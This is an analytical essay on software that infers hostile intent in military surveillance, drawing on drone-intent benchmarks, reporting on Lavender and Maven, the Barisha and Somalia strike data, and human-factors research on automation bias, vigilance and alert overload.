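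*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 990 simulated drone flights that had five purposes: passing through, reconnaissance, probing a boundary, striking and escaping. Twenty-two flight programs generated the movements, and the researchers held some back for testing, so the software had to recognise a familiar purpose in an unfamiliar style of flying. Their best model was right 71.56% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. This is real progress, but the average rests on at most fifteen ways of flying, because each test run used only one unseen program per purpose, repeated with different scenery and drones. Precision in identifying strikes would also be lower in use, because strikes made up a fifth of the test flights, far above any likely share in real airspace.

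High scores in simulation can also mean that the simulated intents are too easy to tell apart. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) compared a neural network for inferring drone intent with a simple statistical baseline that used eight features. The network scored 94.9% and the baseline 89.9%. The network's advantage was larger when the observations were noisy, so it did learn something useful, but most of its score came from how distinct the simulated behaviours were.

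Bayizere also reports a bug in which the software treated a detector's confidence in its answer as confidence that a drone was present, even when the answer was "no drone". When three detectors correctly found nothing in pure background noise, the system combined their confidence into a threat score of 0.68. The design's threshold for a "critical" alert, which calls for immediate response units, is 0.65. Bayizere found and corrected the error because the right answer was obvious, but if the same bug affected an estimate of a real pilot's intentions, no one could check the score against the truth.

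### Labels that record suspicion

Security services have one plentiful source of examples, their records of past suspects, but a model trained on these learns to predict suspicion. At the invented perimeter, suppose guards investigate every alert and correctly record the 4.75 real intruders a day, but also label 2 of the 100 daily false alarms "probable hostile". Almost 30% of the "hostile" examples for the next model are then wrong. If the guards are quicker to suspect people from one village, the model will score that village higher, more of its residents will trigger alerts, and the guards will record more of them as probable hostiles.

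The records are also one-sided, because guards investigate only the tracks that raise an alert. An intruder the old system missed may therefore be labelled harmless in the training data, and the new system will then learn to miss similar intruders.

### Innocent behaviour and local custom

Many hostile acts look ordinary until shortly before they happen. In Bayizere's account of a drone attack, the distinguishing features appear only in the last 5 to 8 seconds of a 30-second observation, when the drone stops varying its heading and begins its final descent. Software that waits for those seconds gives little warning. If it decides earlier, it has much less evidence to distinguish the attacker from a delivery drone or someone filming a building.

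A man digging beside a road at dawn may be laying a bomb or clearing a drain. How much the digging should count depends on how many people in the area dig for other reasons, which varies from place to place. The same applies to carrying a rifle. Suppose 90% of attackers carry one. If 1% of other men in the area do too, a rifle multiplies the odds that a man is an attacker by 90. In a district where 45% of other men carry one to guard livestock, it only doubles those odds, even though the camera's label, "person with a rifle", is equally accurate in both places.

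Software can label every object on the screen correctly and still misjudge intent, because a cue that signals hostility in one culture may not do so in another. A gathering of armed men might be a militia or a wedding party, and software without local knowledge in its data cannot tell which is more likely. This error is harder to notice than a detector's failure in new terrain, which produces visibly wrong labels. Local advisers can point out such differences, but someone has to ask them before deciding how much weight to give each cue.

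### "Hostile intent" in rules of engagement

Soldiers also have to infer hostile intent, which they do from speed, distance, weapons and behaviour. The US armed forces' standing rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force against US forces or others they protect. Some of the software also draws on rules of engagement, from which Roux and van Vuuren adapted their flags.

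There are two differences, though. First, the legal test concerns what someone is about to do, which a score for belonging to a group or having suspicious friends does not measure. Second, soldiers can gather new evidence by provoking a response. *Judgment and Decision Making in Military Contexts* (Canellas, 2016) lists a sequence for an approaching vehicle: shout a warning, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grille or tyres, and only then destroy the vehicle. If the driver brakes at the first shout, the soldiers learn something that no record of past movements contains. This method can also fail across cultures, because a driver who does not understand the shout, or mistakes the warning shot for an ambush, may speed up.

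### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is the best-known case of software that scores people in a war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for them in the rest of the population, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

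Lavender is described as scoring people for membership of an armed group, which is formally identification. But if an armed force treats membership as sufficient grounds for an attack, the score replaces a judgement about intent.

According to the sources, a manual check of several hundred names found that about 90% were linked to Hamas, and the army approved wide use with an error rate of about 10%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The 10% figure also depends on who counted as linked to Hamas. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Others said the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. If the checkers defined a link to Hamas just as loosely, the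 true error rate was higher than 10%.

The sources also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check can catch a mistake about who is using a phone, but it does not test whether the man is a militant.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, later judged that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

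That correction, which appears in a footnote, weakens the 20-second claim but gives no other figure for review times. It also leaves the error rate uncertain. If commanders set the confidence threshold, they also chose how many wrongly marked people to accept. Outsiders cannot settle either question without the scores, labels and review logs, none of which Israel has published.

### What language models add

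Rules and Bayesian networks need cues expressed as numbers or categories, but much intelligence arrives as text, such as informants' reports, intercepted conversations and patrol logs. Large language models can translate and summarise this text and rank it by apparent importance. A reviewer who asks about a vehicle might get a paragraph drawn from forty reports.

Circular reporting happens when one claim travels through several channels and comes back looking like confirmation. In a report on AI, NATO's chief scientist writes that operational processes lack automatic detection of it. A language model can hide the problem if it condenses three reports from one informant into "multiple sources indicate hostile activity" and drops the references, because the reader can no longer tell that the reports share a source. Language models could also help detect circular reporting, since they can recognise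 differently worded accounts of the same event, but only if the reports record where each claim originated.

Language models can also estimate intent themselves. The best-performing system in *AeroIntent* uses a small model that reads text and images. The model receives up to 30 radar positions, calculated descriptions of the flight such as how directly the drone approached, one camera image and a definition of each of the five purposes. The software scores each label by how likely the model is to give it as the answer, then picks the label with the highest score. Chen and colleagues state that these scores rank the purposes and are not calibrated measures of risk.

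It is unclear how far armed forces use language models in this way, and accounts of Claude's role inside the Maven Smart System differ. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. The two accounts may partly describe the same work, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer nominates it, and a ranked list of such points could be mistaken for a list of suggested targets. But the difference affects how much judgement the officers still had to exercise. Neither account gives an error rate for Claude's suggestions or describes Claude estimating any particular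 person's intentions.

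## Surveillance only or automated judgement of intent: what each choice costs

Software can only estimate intent from outward cues, and often nobody can check whether the estimate is right. An armed force could therefore use software only for surveillance and leave every judgement of intent to people. They would then examine the evidence themselves, but this takes up their time, and people misjudge intent too.

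In the example of the person walking towards the fence after dark, a surveillance-only system might show the operator a person, a long object that looks like a rifle, a path that left the road 400 metres back, and a two-minute pause beside a drain. The operator has to work out what these details mean together, and then do the same for every other alert that night. But the operator can check each detail, for example by zooming in on the object or asking a patrol whether the road is flooded.

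A system that assesses intent might label the same track "hostile, 0.82", which the operator can act on in seconds. If the score is wrong, though, the operator can't tell from it which step went wrong.

Many systems would also use the score to decide which alerts to show the operator. The operator would then still review a harmless person wrongly given a high score, but would not see an alert for a hostile person wrongly given a low one.

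### A second filter at the invented perimeter

The detector at the invented perimeter raises about 105 alerts a day, which include on average 4.75 of the 5 hostile tracks. Suppose the base adds an intent filter that passes 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones:

true alerts = 4.75 × 0.80 = 3.8

false alerts = 100 × 0.10 = 10

precision = 3.8 / 13.8 ≈ 28%

The operator's list shrinks from about 105 alerts a day to 14, and precision rises from 4.5% to about 28%. Misses rise from 0.25 to 1.2 a day.

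The two pass rates are invented, and they apply only to tracks that have already raised an alert. These tracks resemble intruders more than ordinary tracks do, so a filter would perform better in a test on random tracks than it would in use. The example also holds the rates constant, although an intruder who learns what behaviour the filter classifies as innocent can imitate that behaviour. It counts every dropped alert as one the guards treat as harmless, because they will not see it.

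The filter's value depends on how much reviewing the base can do. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer, and one reviewer works eight hours a day, which is enough time for 48 checks. The table compares the filter with three alternatives.

| Invented perimeter, one day | Alerts | Intruders found with 48 checks | Intruders found if someone checks every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
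| Detector alone, alerts in random order | 105 | 2.2 | 4.75 |
| Detector and intent filter | 14 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Detector with a stricter threshold | 14 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Detector, alerts ranked by intent score | 105 | 4.2 | 4.75 |

With one reviewer, the filter raises the number of intruders caught each day from 2.2 to 3.8. With three reviewers, who could check all 105 alerts without the filter, it lowers the number from 4.75 to 3.8. At about 14 hours of reviewing a day, the same number are caught with or without the filter.

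The base could get a similar result without the intent filter by raising the detector's threshold until only 0.1% of harmless tracks trigger it. About 14 alerts a day would remain, and under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, they would include slightly more of the intruders than the filter's alerts do. To do better than the stricter threshold with the same number of false alerts, the filter would have to pass more than about 85% of the true alerts. A rise in precision from 4.5% to 28% therefore does not show that a vendor's software measures intent, since the buyer could get the same rise by changing one setting.

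Ranking works best here because it discards no alerts. The reviewer checks the 14 highest-scoring alerts first, then uses the remaining time to check 34 of the other 91, which contain about one intruder a day. But a busy reviewer may take an alert's low rank as a reason not to check it properly.

If a base uses a filter, guards should check some of the alerts it drops. About 1 in 96 of the dropped alerts is hostile, compared with about 1 in 40,000 of the tracks that never raised an alert. At ten minutes a check, guards would find about one missed intruder for every 16 hours of work, so they could measure how many the filter misses with fairly little work.

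### Information and recommendations in experiments

The perimeter example assumes that a reviewer's checks are equally good whatever the screen shows. Researchers have tested that assumption since at least 1990, when Crocoll and Coury asked participants to identify aircraft in an air-defence simulation and decide whether to engage them. One group had an aid that gave information about an aircraft's identity, another had an aid that recommended an action, a third had both, and a fourth had no aid. When the aids were right, all three helped about equally. When the aids were wrong, people who received a recommendation did worse than people who received only the information.

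Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated command post in which 18 participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only listed relevant information, such as distances. Three others gave advice by listing all the pairings in ranked order, the best three, or only the best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Reliable help made decisions faster. At 80% reliability, the aids' mistakes reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of advice than with information alone. At 60%, mistakes reduced accuracy both with advice and with information alone.

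The result at 60% matters for surveillance-only systems because it suggests that leaving the decision to people is a safeguard only if the information they receive is fairly good. If the system labels a rock as a person, having an operator interpret that label does little to prevent a mistake.

Recommendations can lead to more correct decisions overall than information does, even if people do worse with them when the aid is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that people decide correctly 95% of the time after a good recommendation and 60% after a bad one, compared with 90% after good information and 75% after bad information. Recommendations then lead to more correct decisions if the aid is right more than 75% of the time. An armed force might still prefer information if the extra errors after bad recommendations are strikes on harmless people and the extra errors after good information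 are only delays.

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments, including these two, that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation came with better performance and −1 if every increase came with worse performance.

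When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). More automation was also associated with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29), but results were mixed, with five of the 11 experiments that measured awareness showing a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

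The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared help with analysing information and help with choosing an action, where the figures were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because the individual results suggest that it comes from only two experiments, whose values of −0.82 and −1 average to about −0.90.

Applying the meta-analysis to intent assessment raises two further problems. First, it measured recovery from a complete breakdown, which an operator can hardly overlook, whereas a wrong intent score appears on a screen that seems to be working normally. Second, an estimate of intent resembles a diagnosis, which the meta-analysis classes as analysing information, but the steep losses appeared when software went on to recommend what to do. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against automatically recommending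 a strike than against labelling a track "suspicious". The difference may be small in practice, because under rules of engagement that permit force against hostile intent, labelling a track "hostile" comes close to recommending force.

Not every experiment fits the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people had higher awareness and a lower workload when software selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. The clearest loss came from having software carry out the decision, which made recovery worse when the system failed. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports keeping people involved in carrying out decisions. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but left weapon release to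 them than when it did everything.

It is also unclear how well such results apply to a real operations room, because most participants in the pooled experiments were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. That doubt seems fair for a Maven cell, where several people check each other's work and argue about a target, but it applies less to a single guard with a single screen.

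The pooled experiments all predate current AI models, and few experiments have tested newer systems directly. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the closest recent one. Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from a decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. This suggests that the amount of evidence on the screen affects decisions with modern systems too, although the experiment did not compare showing evidence with giving a verdict. Better models could change the result in either direction. They make fewer mistakes, so bad advice is rarer, but people may handle each remaining mistake worse if Rovira and colleagues' result at 80% reliability holds.

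### Barisha: a correct detection and a disputed judgement

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

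Barakat told NPR (2023) that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, and that the shortest route to his village ran through Barisha. Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days after the raid that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". In 2020 the Pentagon concluded that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, according to NPR's *Pentagon reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi raid*. It later opened a second review but never released the results, Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

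The military based its case for hostile intent on a short sequence of events. Fighters had shot at US troops, and the troops had fired back. The van then passed through the same spot and drove towards other troops further down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of the van, then attacked it when it kept going. But NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports that the driver had hardly any time to respond between the warning shots and the strike. At 40 km/h, a van covers 50 feet in less than a second and a half. The van's failure to stop was weak evidence of hostile intent, because a driver's response to a warning shot can reveal intent only if the driver has time to understand it and brake.

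At Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people then made the disputed judgement. Nobody has reported that software judged intent. A surveillance-only system can therefore contribute to a wrongful strike without making any error, by drawing a commander's attention to someone when the commander has little time and expects an attack. The detection may not have changed the outcome, since the van was heading towards troops who might have seen it anyway.

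Software that judges intent might not have saved the men. It would have had much the same cues as the commander: a van coming from the scene of a firefight, approaching troops and not stopping. A simple set of rules would probably have scored the van as hostile. A model that included the local roads might have given less weight to the van's direction, because anyone driving home to Barakat's village would have come the same way.

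The same ability to spot what people miss can also save lives. Lawfare's review of Manson's book describes an earlier raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. At the time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Soldiers on a raid have good reason to want such warnings even from a poor detector, as long as a person's presence is not treated as evidence of an attack.

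### October 2023: preparations that people misread

People with good surveillance can still make the opposite error and judge a real attack unlikely. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Cameras, radar and underground sensors covered the border, and Israeli surveillance had picked up many of the preparations. Soldiers who monitored the cameras later told journalists that they had spent months reporting unusual training and other activity near the fence, and that their superiors had not taken the reports seriously.

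In November 2023, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for an attack like that of 7 October 2023, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the warning. Many senior officers believed that Hamas was unwilling or unable to attack on that scale.

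Automating the judgement of intent might not have prevented this failure. A model trained on earlier Hamas exercises would have learned to treat them as harmless, because none had led to an invasion. The shortage of confirmed cases is worst for an attack without precedent. Software that compared each exercise with the captured plan, step by step, might have raised an alarm. But the analyst had already made that comparison, and the warning failed because an officer did not believe it. The same officer would have had to believe an automated warning for it to work.

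Automation could still have helped in a more modest way, by collecting the camera operators' reports, the exercise and the captured plan in one place. Ten warnings are harder to dismiss in a single list than when they arrive separately. The software would only need to link related observations and show where each came from, without scoring intent.

The attack also showed that surveillance equipment is physically vulnerable. On the morning of 7 October, Hamas used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns along the fence. A force that relies on people to interpret sensor feeds needs to decide beforehand what they should conclude when several feeds fail at once.

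### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha was a single strike, so it can't show whether better detection leads to more or less harm over a campaign. In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, published an attempt to answer that question, written by Shabibi and produced with The Intercept. The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's models reached Somalia in December 2017 with those for the two years after. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

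| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or roughly two-thirds. The other 19 come from a higher death toll per strike.

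The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may also be due to chance. The share went from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the risk had not changed, a difference of that size would still appear about one time in four.

According to *Back Again* (2023), an academic study that used its data, Airwars builds its records from US and Somali news media, military statements, Amnesty International, answers to freedom-of-information requests and Somali social media. After excluding claims that Airwars considered unsubstantiated, the study counted 329 likely US strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda. US Africa Command had acknowledged 245 of them, so about a quarter had no official confirmation. The number of reported deaths can also rise because more journalists and researchers are looking.

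The official casualty figures are no more reliable. AFRICOM claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day, Amnesty alleged that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' concern that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, which would keep the official figure low even if many civilians died.

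The larger difficulty is that other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without AI.

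The timing supports that explanation. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. The count combines the two countries, but Maven arrived in Somalia only in the last weeks of that year, so it cannot have caused most of the increase.

To separate the effects, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes carried out under the same rules without it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which ones did and may not always know. After a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, the military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official had said the strikes used AI targeting, but a spokesperson later said the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine-learning algorithms,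 according to Airwars.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Without Maven, looser rules might have led to even more deaths, in which case the software would have helped. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures to support this.

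Somalia illustrates a risk that exists whether or not software judges intent. Better detection gives commanders more candidates to consider. If they wrongly judge 5% of candidates to be hostile, doubling the candidates doubles the number of wrong judgements. Shereshevsky makes a related argument about lawful targets, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but do not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or process every target. An AI system could remove that practical limit by producing 50 legitimate targets a day, where people might identify 100 in a year.

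Shereshevsky presents this as theory and says it is an open question whether states would cause less destruction without the software. In a war between bitter enemies, they might attack targets as fast as people could find them.

### What automated assessment does better

Some tasks leave too little time for people to interpret everything. A missile that travels at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 20 km away arrives in 67 seconds. A crew with 30 tracks on the screen would have about two seconds for each. Software that ranks the tracks by arrival time and closest approach is nearly indispensable here. It is also fairly easy to supervise, because the operator can see the speed, height and course used to rank each track. This case for ranking missiles does not apply to scoring people by their phone contacts.

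Software can also wait to take over part of the judgement until the operator needs help. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets from a drone's camera as enemy or unknown, directed a ground robot, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that had moved. They worked either without help, with software that always recognised targets for them, or with software that did so only when they began to miss changes on the map.

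Both kinds of help improved awareness, reduced workload and helped people notice more changes on the map. The last two benefits were greater when the help came only as needed. The experiment did not vary how often the software was wrong, so it measured the benefits of automation but not the harm from its errors. But it shows that the choice need not be permanent. A base could leave judgements of intent to its operators on a quiet night and turn on ranking when there are many alerts.

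Another advantage is that developers can test an intent model in ways that nobody can test an officer. They can run it on thousands of recorded tracks, change a single detail and see how the score responds. If they change only the village a walker came from and the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, they have found a bias without needing to know what any of the walkers intended. They can't replay the approach to Barisha for the same commander with the van coming from a different direction.

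An intent model can also lower suspicion. A commander who sees a vehicle approaching may not know that 40 others took the same road at the same hour that week. Software with the records can show this immediately, which may be its most useful contribution to a decision like the one at Barisha. It doesn't have to judge intent to do this, and the commander can check the count against the recorded tracks.

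Whether software that judges intent would reduce mistakes overall depends on how often people are wrong without it, which armed forces seldom publish. A model that misjudged 20% of approaching vehicles would be alarming, but still better than soldiers who misjudged 30%. Checkpoints would be a good place to measure this, because troops often find out afterwards who was in the vehicle. The troops would have to record every judgement, including those made when nobody fired.

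## Attention, workload and time: why people watching alerts miss errors

The perimeter calculations so far assumed that a reviewer who checks an alert always gets it right. Real reviewers lose concentration and run short of time, even if their trust in the software matches its reliability.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, aircrews searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated but missed more signals the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

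Mackworth built a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step every second. About 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. In results he published in 1948, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

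Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of experiments that followed. They report that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by interrupting observers with a phone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect, so ordering tired guards to stay alert probably helps little.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, note that the decline is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but that its cause is still disputed. Observers may get worse at telling a target from the background, or they may grow more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that researchers cannot separate these explanations by counting detected targets alone. They also need to count false reports,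 which fall when people become more cautious. Observers may also stop looking, and Klein and Feltmate warn that this would be hard to distinguish in the data from a combination of caution and poorer discrimination. The remedy depends on the cause. A rule to report anything doubtful might help a cautious observer, but it would not help one who has stopped looking.

Software that watches continuously and can sound an alarm removes part of this problem. Mackworth's result applies more directly to a person on the loop, who may watch for hours without needing to intervene.

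### Rare targets

People who review alerts are also more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

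At the invented perimeter, about 1 alert in 22 is hostile, which falls between the two lower rates in that experiment. If the operator missed 16% to 30% of the real intruders among the alerts, they would miss 0.8 to 1.4 a day, compared with 0.25 a day for the detector. An operator who can zoom in and replay the video should do better than someone judging a single cluttered image, but even with a fairly small lapse rate, the operator would miss more intruders than the detector does.

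The effect has several causes. People who expect to find nothing may stop searching sooner. Some also get so used to pressing "no target" that they press it before they have finished looking, and an undo button could let them correct some of these mistakes.

Mind wandering may be a third contributor. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the effect of rarity to these lapses. The evidence that rarity itself makes minds wander is weaker, because the best-fitting statistical model for displays that contained a target did not include rarity. The participants were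 also working at home for £12, so they had less reason to concentrate than a guard who might be attacked.

Most of these experiments use separate images, but the effect persists when people watch a continuous feed, as guards often do. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants looked for two kinds of target, and they missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to find it.

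People are also much more likely to miss things they almost never see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A guard might therefore be good at recognising the usual intruder, who walks up with wire cutters, but still dismiss one who crawls under a tarpaulin.

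Practice with frequent targets can help people detect rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of practice in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right increased the detection of rare targets. The bursts also led to more false alarms.

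### Alarms that are usually false

About 95% of the alerts at the perimeter are false. In laboratory experiments, people respond less often and more slowly to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms to interrupt students working on another task. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when 25% were genuine. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly to warnings that were less often correct.

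This behaviour is partly sensible, since responding to false alarms takes time from other work. It becomes dangerous if the operator applies the average to every alert without checking the evidence for each. An operator at the perimeter who answered 4.5% of alerts at random would find a real intruder about once every five days.

Experienced staff with other sources of information may avoid this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored genuine alerts or responded later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers follow the traffic themselves and can judge an alert against what they know. The laboratory results probably apply better to a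 guard who sees only what the software flags.

### Losing the picture

Automation can also prevent operators from building that picture. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the failures they did not foresee. The operator must take over in the hardest situations, with little recent practice and without having followed events. She also argued that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

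Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, with help that ranged from advice to full automation, and then the automation failed. Those who had been using full automation were slower to decide on their own. They could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less well what the facts meant. An operator may therefore name every object on the screen and still not notice that the system's conclusion makes no sense. This loss isn't inevitable, though, since Onnasch and colleagues found mixed results for awareness in their meta-analysis.

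Someone who has watched the road at the perimeter for a month may know that a farmer walks home past the fence at nine every evening, but someone who sees only alerts has to treat the farmer as a new, unknown person each time.

More human involvement is not always better. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make crashes more likely. But a launch is a brief, well-understood manoeuvre that engineers can test many times, unlike deciding whether a stranger is hostile.

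### Thirty alerts in an hour

Suppose an ordinary check at the perimeter takes three minutes, not the ten assumed earlier for a careful check. The 105 daily alerts would then take five and a quarter hours, which one person could manage in a day if the alerts were evenly spaced.

But alerts tend to come in clusters, for example when the wind picks up or a herd of goats crosses the field. Thirty alerts in an hour take 90 minutes to check. If they arrive two minutes apart and the operator takes them in order, the last one waits 29 minutes. A person 400 metres away, walking at 5 km/h, reaches the fence in just under five minutes. From the third alert on, such a person would reach the fence before the operator finished the check.

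Queues form even when the operator has enough time in total. If alerts arrive at random and every check takes *s* minutes, the standard formula for the average wait is

average wait = *us* / [2(1 − *u*)]

where *u* is the share of the operator's time that the checks take up.

| Alerts per hour, three minutes each (invented) | Operator busy | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (the daily average) | 22% | 25 seconds |
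| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | keeps growing |

When an operator is busy 90% of the time, the average alert waits almost a quarter of an hour, though a manager may see that workload as efficient. In the fog example, checking more than 900 false alerts a day would take over 45 hours, so no single operator could keep up.

The operator can also work faster. At 20 seconds each, the 30 alerts take ten minutes. In 20 seconds, the operator can look at the image, replay a few seconds of video, see that the "person" is a deer, and compare the position with the patrols on the map. The operator can't replay half an hour of movement and discover that the tracker swapped two people, call a patrol and wait for its answer, find out whether three intelligence reports came from one informant, or check whether a building's database entry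 is still correct. A 20-second check can catch many errors in detection and classification but few errors in the judgement of intent. The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender would have had the same limits.

Operators can spend more time on some alerts than on others. If they take a quick 20-second look at each of the 30 alerts, they have 50 minutes left in the hour, enough for 16 full checks. This works if they can safely dismiss the other 14 after the quick look. But an operator who expects another deer is most likely to miss a person during that look.

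### Why the last errors are the hardest to catch

At the perimeter, most alerts are wrong, so the operator gets plenty of practice at rejecting them. A reviewer of a very accurate system instead has to find rare targets, the system's errors, among many correct outputs.

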